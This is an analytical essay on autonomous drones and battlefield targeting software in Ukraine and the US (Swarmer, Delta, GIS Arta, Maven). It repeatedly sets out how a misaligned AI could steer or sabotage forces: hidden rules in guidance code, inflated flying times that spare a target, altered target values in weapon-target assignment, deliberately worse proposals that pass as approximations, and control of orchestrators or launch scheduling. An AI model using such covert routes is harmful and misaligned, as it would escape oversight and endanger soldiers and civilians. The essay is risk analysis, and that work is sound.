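Suppose an army has 10,000 drones, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing during a major attack. The expected number of failures is 10. If the faults are independent, like bad solder joints, fewer than 20 drones will fail more than 99% of the time, and the army can bring a few spares. If the fault is in software that all the drones share, the expected number is still 10, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that all 10,000 fail together, and otherwise none do. The last row of the table shows a compromise, in which the army divides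 the drones equally among ten independently written versions of the software.

| Source of the fault | Expected failures | Chance that none fail | Chance that all 10,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults in each drone | 10 | About 1 in 22,000 | Effectively zero |
| One program shared by all | 10 | 999 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ten separate programs, 1,000 drones each | 10 | About 99 in 100 | Effectively zero |

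The three fleets are equally reliable on average. With ten programs, a failure is about ten times as likely as with one, but it would probably disable only 1,000 of the 10,000 drones. Real programs would be more likely to fail together than this assumes, because developers often build on the same open-source models.

Testing more drones doesn't necessarily reveal a shared fault. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a model that developers train on many landscapes but test only in temperate Europe, and that performs badly in the tropics. Every copy could pass the European test and fail in the same jungle. A hidden rule is worse, because its author can choose when it takes effect. The 1-in-1,000 figure describes an accident, so it can't be used to estimate the risk of sabotage. A brigade would also struggle to notice a rule that spoiled a few more attacks if half of all guided drones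 miss anyway.

Armies have some protection against shared faults because they usually launch drones a few at a time. An accidental fault would probably show up in the first day's losses, and developers could then correct the rest of the fleet. Ukrainian engineers already retrain their models often to keep up with new decoys and camouflage, although each update could spread a fault as easily as repair one. Jajcay complains that a single unit often gets its drones from many organisations, which is bad for quality, but this also limits how many drones share a flaw.

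A rule hidden in the guidance software of 10,000 drones has no effect until someone launches them. Somebody who only writes the software could make every drone lose its lock on the day of a decisive attack, which might lose the battle, but they couldn't send the drones anywhere. An officer who only orders launches can mass drones against a chosen place, but if they are lock-on drones, the officer still needs pilots to pick the targets. If the drones search for their own targets, a person or an AI that both wrote the software and ordered the launches would control an armed force with very few people in a position to refuse. Each drone has no more power in this case than in the others, so a misaligned AI would gain far more from writing the guidance code or scheduling the launches than from running on a drone's chip.

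### Could massed autonomous weapons cause a global catastrophe?

Some researchers worry that whoever controlled enough of these weapons could kill on the scale of a nuclear war. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years. They conclude that autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause one in the near future, because of their cost relative to existing weapons and limits on production.

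The opposing case relies on low cost. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate by Anthony Aguirre that small anti-personnel drones might cost $100 each. If half of them succeeded and delivery doubled the price, causing 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million, about as much as one American Minuteman III nuclear missile.

Experience in Ukraine suggests that this is optimistic. Ukraine's defence minister said that its drones killed or seriously injured more than 240,000 Russian soldiers in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War estimates that Ukraine built close to three million FPV drones that year. That is about 12 drones built for each casualty, whereas Aguirre assumes two. Each of Jajcay's sorties cost about $500, so at these rates a million casualties would take 12 million drones and $6 billion, before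 any extra cost of delivery. Soldiers dig in and jam drones, and many of the drones attacked equipment, so the number needed per casualty could be much lower for unprotected civilians. Many governments could afford either price, but those with nuclear weapons already have a cheaper way to kill a million people.

Limited supply no longer looks like a reason to dismiss the danger. Maas and colleagues relied partly on a 2019 estimate that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over ten years. Russia and Ukraine together built about five million FPV drones in 2025 alone, although most of these still need a pilot and the old estimate presumably counted larger aircraft.

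Delivery remains a much harder problem, and Maas and colleagues leave it largely unexamined. Jajcay's drones flew up to about ten kilometres from their operators. An attacker would have to bring millions of such weapons close to their victims in several parts of the world, and either hide the preparations or overcome whoever tried to stop them. Deadlier payloads would reduce the number of drones needed, but the payloads would then be the scarce item. Alexey Turchin, whom Maas and colleagues also discuss, thinks that drone swarms could become a global catastrophic risk only under specific conditions, including extremely cheap production, weak defences and militaries that adopt swarms as a strategic offensive weapon. Zachary Kallenborn, who has argued for treating swarms as weapons of mass destruction, compares their potential destruction to that of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs, but not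 to that of most modern nuclear weapons.

Their conclusion seems right for a million deaths, but it is less reassuring about seizing power. A faction that wanted to seize a capital would need to kill far fewer people. It might need only to frighten a few battalions into staying in their barracks, and all the drones could be in one country. Maas and colleagues themselves list mass internal repression as an under-explored case. Ukraine's factories built about 8,000 FPV drones a day in 2025, so they could build the fleet of 10,000 in the example above in little more than a day. The faction would still need the authority to collect the drones, move them into range and order the launch.

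## One AI directing a group of drones

With lock-on guidance, a pilot still has to choose a target for every drone. Group software, which provides mission-level autonomy, lets one person give several drones a shared task, such as destroying three vehicles in a wood. Most of the choices the person then leaves to the software hardly matter, but some determine which parts of the task get done.

### How the software divides a task

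Suppose three drones have three targets and each drone can attack only once. The software looks for the plan with the least total flying time. The table gives the minutes each drone needs to reach each target.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Drone 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Drone 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

One common method is an auction. Each drone calculates its flying time to each target and broadcasts these times as bids, and the lowest bid wins. Drone 1 has the lowest bid, two minutes for target 1, so it takes that target. Of the remaining bids, drone 2's three minutes for target 2 is the lowest. Drone 3 takes target 3 at four minutes, which brings the total flying time to nine minutes. The other five ways of pairing the drones with the targets take between 11 and 15 minutes, so the auction found the best plan.

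If the drones need to strike at the same time, the software can also stagger their departures. Drone 3 leaves first, drone 2 a minute later and drone 1 a minute after that, so all three arrive together.

An auction this simple can assign targets inefficiently. If one drone needs two minutes to reach a near target and three to reach a far one, while another needs three and ten, the first drone wins the near target and the second must fly ten minutes to the far one. The total flight time is 12 minutes, and swapping the targets would have cut it to six. More elaborate auctions reduce such mistakes by letting drones outbid each other in later rounds. Auctions suit drones because they only have to exchange a few numbers by radio, and the group can keep working if any one of them crashes.

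Now suppose that drone 3 crashes on the way. If each remaining drone takes one target, the plan with the lowest total time sends drone 1 to target 1 and drone 2 to target 2, and takes five minutes. Leaving out target 2 instead would take at least seven minutes, and leaving out target 1 at least nine. The software drops target 3 because it is the furthest from the remaining drones, although nobody said that it mattered least. The operator asked for three targets and the software chose which two to attack, which is a small decision about ends.

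Designers can give people some control over this decision by adding a penalty, measured in minutes, for each target the group misses. If the penalty for target 3 is more than two minutes higher than the penalties for the others, the software gives up target 2 instead. But someone has to enter the right penalties before the flight. If target 3 is a radar that would threaten the next day's air raid, the calculation doesn't take the raid into account unless someone has entered that information.

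A misaligned AI could exploit the same calculation. If it overstated both surviving drones' flying time to target 1 by five minutes, the plan with the least flying time would spare target 1, and the choice would look ordinary in the records unless a reviewer compared the flying times with a map. With all three drones in the air, adding five minutes to each drone's time to target 1 would not change the plan, because there would still be a drone for each target. The AI can influence what the group attacks only when there are fewer drones than targets, and in this example it can spare only one target.

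### Groups of three in Ukraine

The best-documented combat use of software that coordinates a group of drones involves Swarmer, a company whose programs run on many types of drone. Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* reproduces part of a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report, which describes a typical attack on a Russian trench. A reconnaissance drone maps the route, and two drones carrying small bombs follow it. The drones then determine which one releases its bombs first, and when. A Ukrainian officer told the newspaper that his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. Other units had used as many as eight.

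*Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of the same reporting, adds that the software uses each bomber's distance to the target, remaining battery power and munitions to decide when it acts. The bombers continue until they detect that the target has been destroyed. The software therefore also decides when the task is finished, and a mistake could waste bombs or leave the target intact.

Swarmer has tested the software with 25 drones and designed it to manage up to 690. These figures are weak evidence of how the software performs in combat. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) that one operator could potentially control 20 or more drones, but that the numbers were lower in practice. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that early missions overloaded the communication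 networks. The company also cites more than 82,000 combat missions, but this figure counts uses of its software and may include many flights by single drones.

A Ukrainian colonel says in an undated Janes report that swarming software exists but "is not combat proven yet". He may have been speaking before the attacks that the Journal described. He also defines swarming more strictly, as several drones striking a target together without an operator's involvement, whereas Swarmer's groups have an operator.

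According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the operator sets the zone where the drones search, orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance video, and can abort the mission. The Kyiv Independent also reports that people select the targets and authorise the strikes. If so, the groups would not count as autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition, because a person picks each target. The operator's control is slow, though, because avoiding jamming limits them to one transmission to the group a minute. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in that time.

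Group software also reduces the number of people needed for a mission. Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) reports that Swarmer cut the crew from nine people to three: a navigator, a planner and a drone operator. Kupriienko wanted to expand groups into the hundreds and add ground robots armed with grenade launchers. He expected ordinary soldiers to be able to set the basic terms of a mission, which would make trained pilots less important.

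### Tests in the United States, Britain and China

The Pentagon has spent 2026 trying to catch up. Its Chief Digital and AI Office admitted in a solicitation that the United States "lacks the inventory and the doctrine" to use cheap robots in coordinated masses. The solicitation is for Swarm Forge, a project to develop groups of small drones of different types. The office wants the drones to work in a "non-deterministic manner", which presumably means adapting to events instead of following a script. MeriTalk reports that the project aims to produce complete packages of drones, software and tactics that can go to units within 90 days.

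Swarm Forge has so far demonstrated less than this. An unnamed official told DefenseScoop (2026) that, at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator commanded three types of armed FPV drone, which hit their targets almost simultaneously. The official called it the first armed drone swarm on American soil. A March DefenseScoop article (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned a larger trial, called Crucible, for June. In May, the office's head, Stanley, described Swarm Forge to Congress as "semi-autonomous" and still being tested (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026).

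A second body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), could receive much more money. Trimble, in *Debrief*, reports that it started in late 2025 with $225 million and that the Pentagon has requested $54.6 billion for it for fiscal 2027. The request doesn't show that the group has any large swarms. SamSearch's *DoD Grants Shield AI Contract for LUCAS Drone Autonomous Software Integration* describes one of its more concrete projects, putting Shield AI's Hivemind software on LUCAS attack drones so that they can operate in groups. The Pentagon scheduled a demonstration for autumn 2026.

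DAWG also helped launch a competition for software that could direct many different groups. Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announces up to $100 million for a program that turns a commander's spoken or written orders into instructions for a fleet of machines. DAWG's director, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, wants people to give orders in plain language, stating the effects they want and their constraints, timing and priorities. He also wants them to understand at all times what the system is doing and why. These aims could conflict, because the software has more to work out when an order is broader, which gives the person more to follow.

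America's allies are at a similar stage. In June 2026, Australian, American and British soldiers tested groups of drones on Salisbury Plain in England. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes the drones "autonomously picking out targets among woodlands". But spotting a vehicle in a wood is only part of an attack, and the soldiers had programmed the groups.

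China has flown larger groups in public. In 2017 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together, and in 2020 it showed a truck that launches drones from 48 tubes. Flying in formation is much easier than dividing up targets while an enemy jams the radios and shoots drones down. A staged display also reveals little about who would choose the targets in a war, and these displays are several years old, so they are a poor guide to what China's military can do now.

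### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the US armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a four-star officer will lead it and that it will have "service-like authorities". This suggests that the command could buy equipment and develop its own specialists, much as the Army or Navy does. Hegseth said he wanted to "fuse procurement with operations", so that soldiers and engineers could quickly change their drones in response to experience. He gave a temporary team, Project Agincourt, a year to prepare the command.

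Under a 30 November memo reported in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the team is to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December, nominate a commander by 7 January and have the command start operating by 1 October 2027. Setting up a new unified combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

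It is not yet clear how many drones the new commander would direct in battle. The approved mission is mainly to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" for the whole force. US Special Operations Command also has some powers like those of a service, yet the regional commanders usually direct its troops once they deploy. The drone command might work the same way. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component command, so some authority will probably stay with the services.

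### Would one command mean one program?

Drones under one command need not all run the same software. Each drone has a program for flying and guidance, a group has a program that divides tasks, and an operator may use another to direct several groups. An army could standardise any of these without standardising the rest.

The drones will probably remain varied. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from several manufacturers. Hegseth also wants to move decisions and money closer to front-line units, which might then choose different equipment.

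The software that directs the drones could become more uniform, because the orchestrator programs that the Pentagon is testing are "vehicle-agnostic", meaning that they work with many makes of drone. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the department had advanced the programme by November. It quotes Max Strasiser, the department's program manager for unmanned systems, who is also one of the two leaders of Project Agincourt. The people designing the new command are therefore closely connected to the software that could direct its drones.

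If every unit adopted the same orchestrator, buying drones from many manufacturers would offer much less protection against a fleet-wide fault. A misaligned AI in the orchestrator could send every make of drone a valid instruction to go to the wrong place or stay on the ground, without having to corrupt each drone's guidance program.

However, the Pentagon expects to make several awards in the competition, so it may have more than one orchestrator. Common standards are another alternative. After the trials on Salisbury Plain, the British Army's *Strength in swarms* emphasised that machines need common languages to work together. Programs written by different companies can exchange messages in a shared format, as email programs do. A flaw in the standard could still affect both companies' programs, but an error in one company's task-allocation code would not automatically appear in the other's.

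Putting drone forces under one command therefore makes them more likely to share software, but does not guarantee it. Two details seem more important than how the forces are organised. One is whether a single office can update the software on every drone, because whoever controlled that office could change thousands of drones at once. The other is whether a unit can still fly its drones after disconnecting them from the orchestrator.

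### When a group would give an AI leverage

Larger groups of drones reduce the number of people who could refuse an order. Suppose an army operated 60,000 drones, about as many as the Pentagon plans to buy, with a crew of three for each group. It would need 60,000 people for groups of three drones, 9,000 for groups of 20, and only 261 for groups of 690, the most that Swarmer's software is meant to manage. These figures assume that all the drones are launched at once, which no army would do, and leave out everyone who prepares them on the ground.

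The need for ground crews is currently a larger obstacle to scale than the software. In DroneXL's *Ukrainian Drone Swarm Startup Swarmer Raises $17.9M In Record Defense Tech Funding* (2025), Kupriienko says scale is limited because "each drone requires a team that will carry it, prepare it, check it." Such a team could also ground a group of drones by not changing their batteries, if it saw a reason to.

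Machines may eventually take over some of this work. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the US Army has chosen six companies to build prototypes of driverless ground vehicles that carry supplies to the front and bring back casualties. A machine that can deliver a crate of bombs is still far from being able to fit them to a drone and check that the drone can fly.

How long a group of drones can keep fighting depends on losses as well as batteries. If a group of 100 lost a tenth of its remaining drones on every flight, fewer than half would be left after seven flights and fewer than ten after 22, even if robots rearmed the survivors perfectly. To affect a campaign for weeks, the group would need a steady supply of new drones, so an AI that directed only the group would depend on whoever supplied them.

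The authority to choose the next task seems to matter most, because without it the other improvements only make the weapon larger. A thousand drones ordered to destroy a particular depot could do enormous damage there but would have no authority to attack anything else. If the order were to keep a road closed until Friday, the software would repeatedly have to decide what counted as a threat, which part of the road to watch and when to stop attacking. Donovan's plain-language orders could easily take this form. Even 20 drones with such an order might delay a brigade on its way to defend the capital, if they could rearm for several days without anyone's help.

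A group of drones would therefore begin to give an AI operational leverage when the group could complete a task, rearm and start another without a person's approval. Swarmer's groups fall well short of this in the reported attacks, because an operator sets the zone and orders the strikes, and a ground crew prepares every drone. An AI that misused one of these groups might spoil an attack on a trench. It would have far more influence if it assigned targets to many units, because people would then launch and rearm the drones on its recommendation.

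## Software that assigns targets to guns and drones in Ukraine

Ukraine already has software that passes targets to thousands of drone and artillery crews. The largest system, Delta, is used for battle management, which means tracking friendly and enemy forces and matching sensors, weapons and targets during combat. A misaligned AI's influence over these crews would depend on how much the software decides between a drone detecting a target and somebody firing.

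Delta began as a shared digital map that a volunteer group, Aerorozvidka, made for soldiers in the Donbas. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* dates its start to 2016 and reports that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence took it over in 2023. In August 2025 the defence minister ordered all levels of the armed forces to use it, according to Janes. The ministry's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026) reports that troops logged more than 200,000 drone strikes in Delta in June 2026.

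### From a red frame to a shot

Méheut and Konovalova (2026), in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, followed one target from an underground command post on the eastern front. Software drew frames on live drone video, green for Russian equipment and blue for Ukrainian forces. A red frame appeared around a Russian soldier running along a line of trees. A duty officer typed in the soldier's coordinates, and Delta marked them with a diamond on a map that every unit nearby could see. Within minutes, three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

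The software recognised the soldier and shared his position. People entered the coordinates and passed the target from one unit to the next.

Delta detects targets automatically using Avengers, an AI platform that the ministry's innovation centre built to find targets in video. In October 2025 the government said that Avengers detected 70% of enemy equipment, taking 2.2 seconds on average, as Kohanets reports in *AI-Powered Battle Network*. By August 2026, according to Janes, the ministry was saying that it detected 70% of all targets, in more than 100,000 video streams a month. These figures come from the organisation that developed the software, and the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how the ministry counted the targets that the software missed.

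The ministry also says Delta carries more than 75,000 streams a day, or about 2.25 million a month. If it counts streams the same way both times, automatic detection covers about one stream in 22. People watch the others, and CEPA describes operators behind the front who follow live drone video and mark Russian positions on the map by hand.

Delta has a module called Target Hub for choosing what to attack a target with once it is on the map. It lists the friendly units that could hit the target, and a command then goes to one of them, according to Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes*. Officers previously wrote a report, sent it up the chain of command and waited for a decision. The 8th Corps says this could take three days and claims that the process now takes minutes. The old procedure gave a senior officer the chance to compare each target with others. Target Hub allows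 some of that comparison, because it lets units rank targets and shows which ones somebody is already attacking, according to the ministry's *DELTA has introduced a module that facilitates the coordination of fire missions*.

Two older tools serve artillery. Another volunteer group, Army SOS, developed the Android app Kropyva after Ukraine's defeats in the Donbas in 2014 and 2015. A soldier marks an enemy position on a tablet, and the app sends the position to nearby guns and helps them fire at the same moment from different places. GIS Arta, which also predates the 2022 invasion, appears to automate more of the process. Army.ca's *Uber for Artillery* describes an algorithm that uses the target's type, position and range to assign "fire missions" to available units, and Asia Times reports that the software selects the gun and sends the coordinates to it automatically.

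| Tool | What it does with a target | Reported time | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avengers | Marks it on drone video | 2.2 seconds on average | Ukrainian government |
| Delta | Shows it to nearby units and lists those that could hit it | 3–5 minutes from report to first artillery rounds, down from at least 20 | A battalion chief of staff |
| Kropyva | Sends it to nearby guns and coordinates their fire | 1 minute for an unplanned target, a third of the earlier time | A writer on military history |
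| GIS Arta | Picks a gun or other weapon | 30 seconds to 2 minutes, down from about 20 minutes | Press reports, mostly from 2022 |

The Kropyva figure comes from Fontanellaz's *….and now something entirely different…*, which does not explain who measured it. For GIS Arta, Asia Times gives 30 to 45 seconds, while Asia Business Daily's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Troops with 'Uber App' Program*, citing The Times, gives one to two minutes. The chief of staff's figure, which Méheut and Konovalova report, is probably the best because he uses the software and says where the interval starts and ends. It is longer than the older figures, some of which may cover only part of the sequence, such as preparing the gun.

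Aiming is becoming automatic too. Ukraine's Bohdana howitzers use a fire-control system called KRIP-A, and Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine develops automated artillery fire control system KRIP-A* (2026) reports that its developer wants to automate more so that guns need fewer people. In the published accounts of all these tools, a person still orders or carries out the attack.

### How one number can move a gun

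With one gun and one target, nobody needs an algorithm. With many of each, somebody has to decide which targets get several guns and which get none. Mathematicians call this the weapon-target assignment problem. In the standard version, the software chooses the assignment that leaves the least enemy value standing, on average:

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

- i numbers the weapons and j numbers the targets.
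- Vⱼ is the value of target j to the side that is shooting.
- pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon i destroys target j if it fires at it.
- xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i fires at target j and 0 if it doesn't. Each weapon fires at one target at most.
- Σⱼ means adding up the results for all the targets, and Πᵢ means multiplying the results for all the weapons.

A target's chance of surviving one shot is 1 − p. The formula multiplies these chances together, which assumes that one gun's miss doesn't make another's more likely. A gun that fires elsewhere has an x of zero, and any number to the power of zero is one, so that gun doesn't change the target's chance of surviving.

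Suppose there are three identical guns and two targets, and each shot has a 0.5 probability of destroying its target. The first target has a value of 10. The table gives the total value remaining after the shots when the second target has a value of 9, and when somebody has raised that value to 11.

| Guns on first target | Guns on second target | Left standing, second target worth 9 | Left standing, second target worth 11 |
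|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10.25 | 12.25 |
| 2 | 1 | **7.0** | 8.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 7.25 | **7.75** |
| 0 | 3 | 11.125 | 11.375 |

When the second target's value is 9, the best plan puts two guns on the first target, which leaves 10 × 0.25 + 9 × 0.5 = 7.0. When it is 11, the best plan puts two guns on the second. Changing that value in the table moves a gun from one target to the other, even though nobody has changed an order and neither target has moved.

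The software would assign no guns to the second target, and all three to the first, only if the second target's value fell below 2.5, a quarter of the first's. Somebody checking the table would be more likely to notice a fall from 9 to 2.4 than the smaller rise from 9 to 11.

Changing the probabilities can also change the assignments. Suppose the values stay at their original 10 and 9, but somebody overstates the guns' chance against the first target as 0.7. The software then treats one gun as likely to be enough for that target and moves another to the second. The army can check a probability against the guns' results. A value is harder to check because it expresses a judgement about what matters in the campaign, and two competent officers could honestly disagree over whether a radar deserves a 9 or an 11.

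Checking the software's proposals is harder than checking its inputs. If every gun fires, three guns and two targets allow eight assignments, while twenty guns and twenty targets allow about 10²⁶. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method quickly finds the best assignment in every large case. Fast programs therefore often produce a good assignment rather than the best one. An officer can see whether a proposal looks sensible but not whether it is the best one, so if a misaligned AI deliberately made a proposal slightly worse, the result might look like an ordinary approximation.

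Designers can add other considerations to the formula, but someone has to supply a number for each one. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) includes the cost of each shot, so that the software can weigh the shells used against the damage. The developers of Delta and GIS Arta don't seem to have published their formulas, and they may not use one like this, but any tool that ranks targets needs some measure of their importance.

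### Who sets the values

Software could do part of the staff's work of ranking targets by the commander's objectives. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) proposes using a large language model to assign interceptors to incoming threats. The paper scores each target on its threat level and its relevance to the mission, such as how close it is to something the defenders want to protect. An AI that set those scores could direct the interceptors without having the authority to assign them.

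Ukraine has a table of target values that guides soldiers rather than software. Under a scheme called Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints, units upload videos of their hits to Delta, and analysts in Kyiv check them. The units spend the points they earn on drones and other equipment in an online government shop. BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* lists some early values: up to 50 points for a rocket launcher, 40 for a destroyed tank and 20 for a damaged one. The government has since made the values secret, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026).

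The ministry has repeatedly changed the point values. An infantryman was at first worth two points, then six and later 12. If a tank stayed at 40 points, its value fell from 20 infantrymen to fewer than four. Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran the scheme as digital minister and later as defence minister, told the BBC, "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes."

His evidence is suggestive but weak. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone operators get game-styled points for Russian kills* quotes him as saying that the increase from two points to six doubled the number of Russians killed in a month, but no group of units kept the old values for comparison. Recorded casualties doubled again in September 2025, which DroneXL (2025) attributes both to the new incentives and to Russia's greater use of infantry. The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’*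 (2025) also reports that the scheme grew from 95 drone units in August to 400 by early November, and units that join have a new reason to film and report hits they might have made anyway.

There is better evidence that points affect which targets crews choose. *Ukraine's "e-Points" Are Steering Drone Teams Towards Higher Value Targets* (Low, 2026) reproduces a Business Insider report in which Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, says the system is "absolutely" changing what soldiers attack. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War adds that it encourages them to attack trucks and barracks more than 100 kilometres behind the front instead of whatever is directly ahead. The rewards are large enough to matter, as units used points to order equipment worth 14 billion hryvnias (roughly $320 million) between January and late April 2026.

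Commanders disagree about whether the points steered crews to the right targets. Gusiev's *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering* describes the dispute, which began soon after Fedorov became defence minister. Ryan O'Leary, an American who had commanded a Ukrainian company, argued that points for infantry had drawn drone crews away from Russian supply lines 10 to 40 kilometres behind the front. Oleksandr Karpyuk, a reconnaissance officer, answered that jamming now stopped many drones from reaching those areas. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, blamed a lack of crews and the army's corps commanders, who all asked him to attack infantry. He had planned for infantry to make up 30% of targets, but the actual share was 39%. Either the points or the corps commanders' requests might explain the gap.

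Crews also adapt to the scheme in ways its designers didn't want. One soldier complained to the BBC that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits and, to earn more points, attacked vehicles that were already disabled. Al-Majdalani (2026), in *Gamified War in Ukraine*, connects such behaviour to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Work that produces no video, such as repair, can also go unrewarded. A misaligned AI that steered an army through rewards would face the same difficulty, since soldiers would do whatever earned points, which might not serve its goals.

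Points steer an army openly, because they work only if crews know what each target is worth. If crews suddenly earned nothing for striking infantrymen, hundreds of units would ask why. But changing a value inside an assignment tool can redirect guns without any crew learning of it. Al-Majdalani argues that officials should debate changes to the points as strategic decisions, and the argument seems even stronger for values that only the software uses. At the June 2026 rate, shifting 1% of strikes from one kind of target to another would redirect about 2,000 strikes a month.

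### What would get in a misaligned AI's way

Crews can refuse a target only if they can tell something is wrong. In the example with three guns, the crew whose gun moved would have fired at a real enemy target either way. A howitzer crew several kilometres from both targets might not know that the first one mattered more.

Local commanders often know which targets they need to hit. Brovdi's corps commanders each had hundreds of drone crews of their own and insisted on the targets they wanted, regardless of the central plan. According to DroneXL, units also stop competing for points when Russian troops attack, and "everybody works together". CSIS reports that each object on Delta's map comes with an image and information about its source, so an officer who doubts a target can contact whoever reported it. This helps with false targets but does little about wrongly valued ones, because no witness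 can confirm a target's value.

Delta runs on servers abroad, which protects it from Russian missiles, and units at the front reach it mainly through Starlink, a commercial satellite network. A unit that loses the link can go back to radio calls, which are slower. An outage would stop any AI from directing that unit through Delta, but the delay might help an AI that was only trying to make the unit fight badly.

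The variety of tools may be a stronger protection. CSIS reports that Delta and Kropyva exchange data but are not fully integrated. Ukraine's military also uses software from the American company Palantir, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). *Ukraine's new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen* (Mukhina, 2026) describes another program, with which one operator assigns targets to drone crews from a tablet. If somebody altered the values in one tool, crews who took their targets from another would carry on as before.

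This protection is shrinking because the tools increasingly rely on the same information. The August 2025 order made Delta, in the minister's words, "the only source for all data exchange" in the armed forces. Early in 2026 the ministry added a module to Delta that replaced paper reports on drone missions, and troops in every corps now use it. Separate tools cannot rank a target that is missing from the shared map, though they could still rank the other targets differently.

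## Joint command networks and who has access to them

Delta connects Ukrainian crews fighting along one front. The US military wants to link sensors and weapons across all its services and around the world, so that an Army radar could find a target for a Navy ship. It calls this Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. "Combined" refers to allies, "joint" refers to the services, and the domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.

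The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Defense Command and Control* (2025) that CJADC2 is a concept for guiding investment, not a system. The Pentagon, which set out CJADC2's goals in 2019, wants to end "swivel chair" analysis, in which an analyst reads several displays and types the information into another system, often because the data have different formats or classification levels. This is slow, but it puts a person between systems, so an AI in one can't affect another unless somebody retypes its output.

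### How Maven Smart System works

Much of the effort now depends on Maven Smart System, a software platform that Palantir builds and runs for the government. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the steps from data to strike. Maven first collects drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other data. Citing Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, CSIS reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, connected 179 data sources in 2024 and has since added more. Computer-vision models then search the images for objects such as vehicles and put a yellow box around each one. Analysts confirm or correct the label.

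When a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen, and watches the result through drones or satellites. The public demonstrations reveal much less about how Maven compares one target with another than about how it matches weapons to a target.

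Maven also uses large language models, which officers can question in ordinary language. Palantir provides tools for building assistants that have access to military data. A former technology chief of the project told Manson that the models can find patterns across thousands of detections, interpret an enemy's intentions and help develop courses of action.

### What the Iran figures measure

The US campaign against Iran in 2026, Operation Epic Fury, was Maven's largest public test. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) gives an official figure for the first four days. The table shows both figures alongside the growth in users.

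| Measure | Figure | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using Maven | More than 20,000 | May 2025 | CSIS |
| People using Maven | About 50,000 | January 2026 | Harper |
| People using Maven | More than 50,000 | May 2026 | Stanley |
| People using Maven | More than 100,000 | September 2026 | Harper |
| Targets struck in Iran | More than 1,000 | First 24 hours | CSIS |
| Targets struck in Iran | More than 2,000 | First 96 hours | Terrill |
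| Targets struck in Iran | 13,000 | 38 days | Harper |

The user figures are hard to reconcile. In his May testimony, Stanley said the number of users had quadrupled during the war, but a colleague later said there were about 50,000 before the war. They may have counted different things, such as accounts and active users.

The target figures count what US forces struck while using Maven, and are very little evidence of how much of the work the AI did. The total would be 13,000 whether the AI had found 500 of the targets or 12,500. Officials have not said how often people rejected the AI's suggestions, or how many of the targets turned out to be mistakes. The first day's total was about three times the campaign's daily average of 340, probably in part because staff had prepared many of those targets before the war.

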